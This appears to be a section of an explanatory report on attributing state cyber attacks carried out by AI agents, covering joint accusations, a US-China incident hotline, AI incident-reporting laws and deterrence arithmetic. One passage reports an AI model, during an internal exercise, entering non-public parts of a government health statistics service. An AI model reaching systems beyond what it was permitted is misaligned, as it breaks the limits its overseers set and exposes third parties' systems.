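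Powerful governments also have little to gain from an independent attribution body. Those with strong intelligence agencies can already accuse others without letting outsiders check their sources, and those that carry out attacks would risk being accused themselves. Several governments are in both positions. American officials, for example, would presumably have welcomed an independent report on NotPetya, which they blamed on Russia, more than one on Stuxnet, which is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. The UN's new cyber forum, which decides by consensus, is therefore unlikely to create such a body.

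### Accusing together

Without such a body, allied governments make accusations together, and they can be reasonably quick. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems that used the American company Viasat's network. It also cut the remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The European Union, Britain, the United States and others blamed Russia on 10 May, less than three months later. Most of them had taken nearly eight months to blame Russia for the NotPetya attack.

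Allies do not always agree on what they have proved. In July 2021, many of them issued statements on the same day about a large intrusion into Microsoft's email software. The United States blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The European Union made the much weaker charge that the activity had come from Chinese territory, and urged China not to allow its territory to be used this way.

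Several accusations may also rest on the same evidence. Suppose six governments investigate an attack separately, and each finds its own evidence that is three times as likely if Russia did it as if someone else did. If the odds were even at the start, the odds that Russia did it are now three to the power of six, or 729 to one. But if all six relied on a report of one intercepted call, and the call is evidence of that strength, the odds are only three to one. When governments issue a joint statement, outsiders usually cannot tell whether they found separate evidence or relied on the same source.

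Joint attributions are still useful, because more governments have examined the case and put their reputations behind it. But they cannot replace a neutral finding in a treaty dispute, because if Norland and five of its allies accused Estmark, Estmark's allies could jointly reject the accusation.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An attack by an AI agent might also be an accident that its own country wants to explain. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for this purpose. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and that the Chinese government used the same phrase but with "AI" instead of "SI". The two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News.

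US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described the channel as a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), which reports his description, also gives a possible example of such an incident. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any individual's records.

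Australia is an American ally. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American operation. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

A useful message would contain details that the victim could check. Estmark could tell Norland which machines its agent had entered and when, and what time Estmark would shut the agent down. If Norland's logs matched and the activity stopped on schedule, Norland would have good evidence that the agent was Estmark's. Estmark's confession would settle attribution, as OpenAI's did for Hugging Face. It would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, since Estmark could send the same message after a spy mission that went wrong.

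By December nobody outside the two governments knew what the channel would be used for. Berkowitz (2026) had noted at the start, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit in November, the investor Stephen Wu was still asking in The Straits Times whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end. Trump returned from Shenzhen with a promise of "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Reuters' account of Bessent's post-summit interview covers human control over military AI but does not mention the channel.

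### What developers have to report

Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither government can count on its own AI companies for the information it would need to pass on. No US federal law specifically requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and two bills that would change this have stalled in Congress. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to reporting them to a regulator.

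China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share the responsibility. Lee and Hedlin add that many of the best technical experts work at research institutes that have no right to inspect a company's internal records. Beijing could presumably order a company to hand over its logs, but officials would first have to know that something had happened, and then be able to understand the logs.

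Some reporting laws do exist. The ones for developers are recent, and the older kind of law applies to the victims of cyber attacks.

| Law | Who must report | What and when |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, to the state, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the most advanced models | Safety incidents, to the state, within 72 hours |
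| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the European Commission's AI Office, without undue delay |
| China's rules on cyber incidents (since November 2025) | Network operators | Serious incidents, to the authorities, within one to four hours for most operators |
| US law on critical infrastructure (2022) | Operators of critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incidents, within 72 hours, under rules the law told CISA to write |

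California's definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a developer might not have to report an agent that quietly entered a foreign statistics service. Reports under the two state laws go to state governments, and a 15-day reporting deadline would be far too long for a hotline. The EU's law does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. None of these laws would require a government's own cyber unit to report to a foreign rival.

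Lee and Hedlin's objection is therefore strong, although Washington could address much of it without China's agreement. Congress could require developers to report, within a day, any unauthorised entry into a foreign system. The channel would then at least carry reports of accidents by American companies, the only such cases made public so far.

### Adding up the odds

A state that deliberately breaks a ban will be punished only if the victim detects the attack, identifies the attacker and then responds. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of detection is 0.8, the chance of attribution once the attack is detected is 0.6, and the chance of a response once the attacker is known is 0.5. The chance of punishment is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.24.

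If the attack is worth 10 units to Estmark, 0.24 times the penalty must be more than 10 to deter it. The penalty therefore has to exceed about 42 units, more than four times what Estmark would gain. The table shows what happens when one thing changes.

| Change | Chance of punishment | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 42 |
| Attribution improves to 0.9 | 36% | 28 |
| Response becomes more likely, at 0.9 | 43% | 23 |
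| A flood of attacks cuts attribution to 0.1 | 4% | 250 |
| The attack succeeds only half the time | 24% | 21 |
| Victim must also prove that an AI agent did it (chance 0.5) | 12% | 83 |

Better defences halve the expected gain from an attack, which helps as much as doubling the chance of punishment. The last row shows that writing AI into the ban means a larger penalty is needed to deter an attack. If the penalty applies only when the victim can prove that an AI agent ran the attack, it has to be twice as large as one that applies to the same damage however it was caused.

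A state may respond to an illegal act with countermeasures, acts that would otherwise be illegal, but these must be proportionate to the injury. If the blackout did 20 units of harm to Norland, Norland could not lawfully use countermeasures to impose a penalty of 42. It could also take measures that break no rule, such as expelling diplomats or ending aid, and its allies could do the same.

The calculation assumes that Estmark's leaders know these chances and weigh them calmly. But they may believe they will never be caught. They may also misjudge the chance of a response, which is higher after a blackout that kills people than after a theft of documents.

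### Accusing the wrong country

Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence, because a country that expects to be blamed anyway has less reason to hold back. Suppose Estmark expects a 10 per cent chance of being punished for someone else's attack even if it launches none itself. Attacking would then raise its risk of punishment only from 10 to 24 per cent, so the penalty would have to exceed 71 units to deter it.

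Blaming the wrong country is an old danger. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into computers at several American military bases. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

AI can also lead to a false accusation. An American military analyst reportedly used a chatbot to assess a Chinese ship and wrongly concluded that it was carrying nuclear material. American aircraft were already in the air to intercept the ship when someone caught the mistake, according to Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, which summarises press accounts. These details are second-hand and need confirmation. If they are right, people gave the chatbot's guess more weight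 as it moved up the chain of command, and the same could happen with an AI system that sorted evidence of treaty violations.

A search can settle an accusation about a ship's cargo, but an accusation about an AI-run cyber attack is harder to disprove. In 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors opened its containers in a Saudi port, with American experts present, and found none. China was furious and the United States refused to apologise, but the inspection had settled the facts. If Norland wrongly accused Estmark of attacking its grid with an AI agent, Estmark would have to show that none of its computers had run the agent, and Norland could always suspect a computer it had not inspected.

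How sure Norland needs to be therefore depends on what it plans to do. Suppose that answering the real attacker would benefit Norland by 10 units. If expelling the wrong country's diplomats would harm it by 5 units, expulsion makes sense once Norland is more than 33 per cent sure, because 5 ÷ (10 + 5) is one third. If bombing the wrong country would harm it by 200 units, Norland would need to be more than 95.2 per cent sure before bombing. British specialists said they were at least 95 per cent sure about the Russian unit behind NotPetya, after years of work on one of the best-documented attacks. Norland would have to decide within days, and it would do better to begin with measures it could withdraw if a later investigation cleared Estmark.
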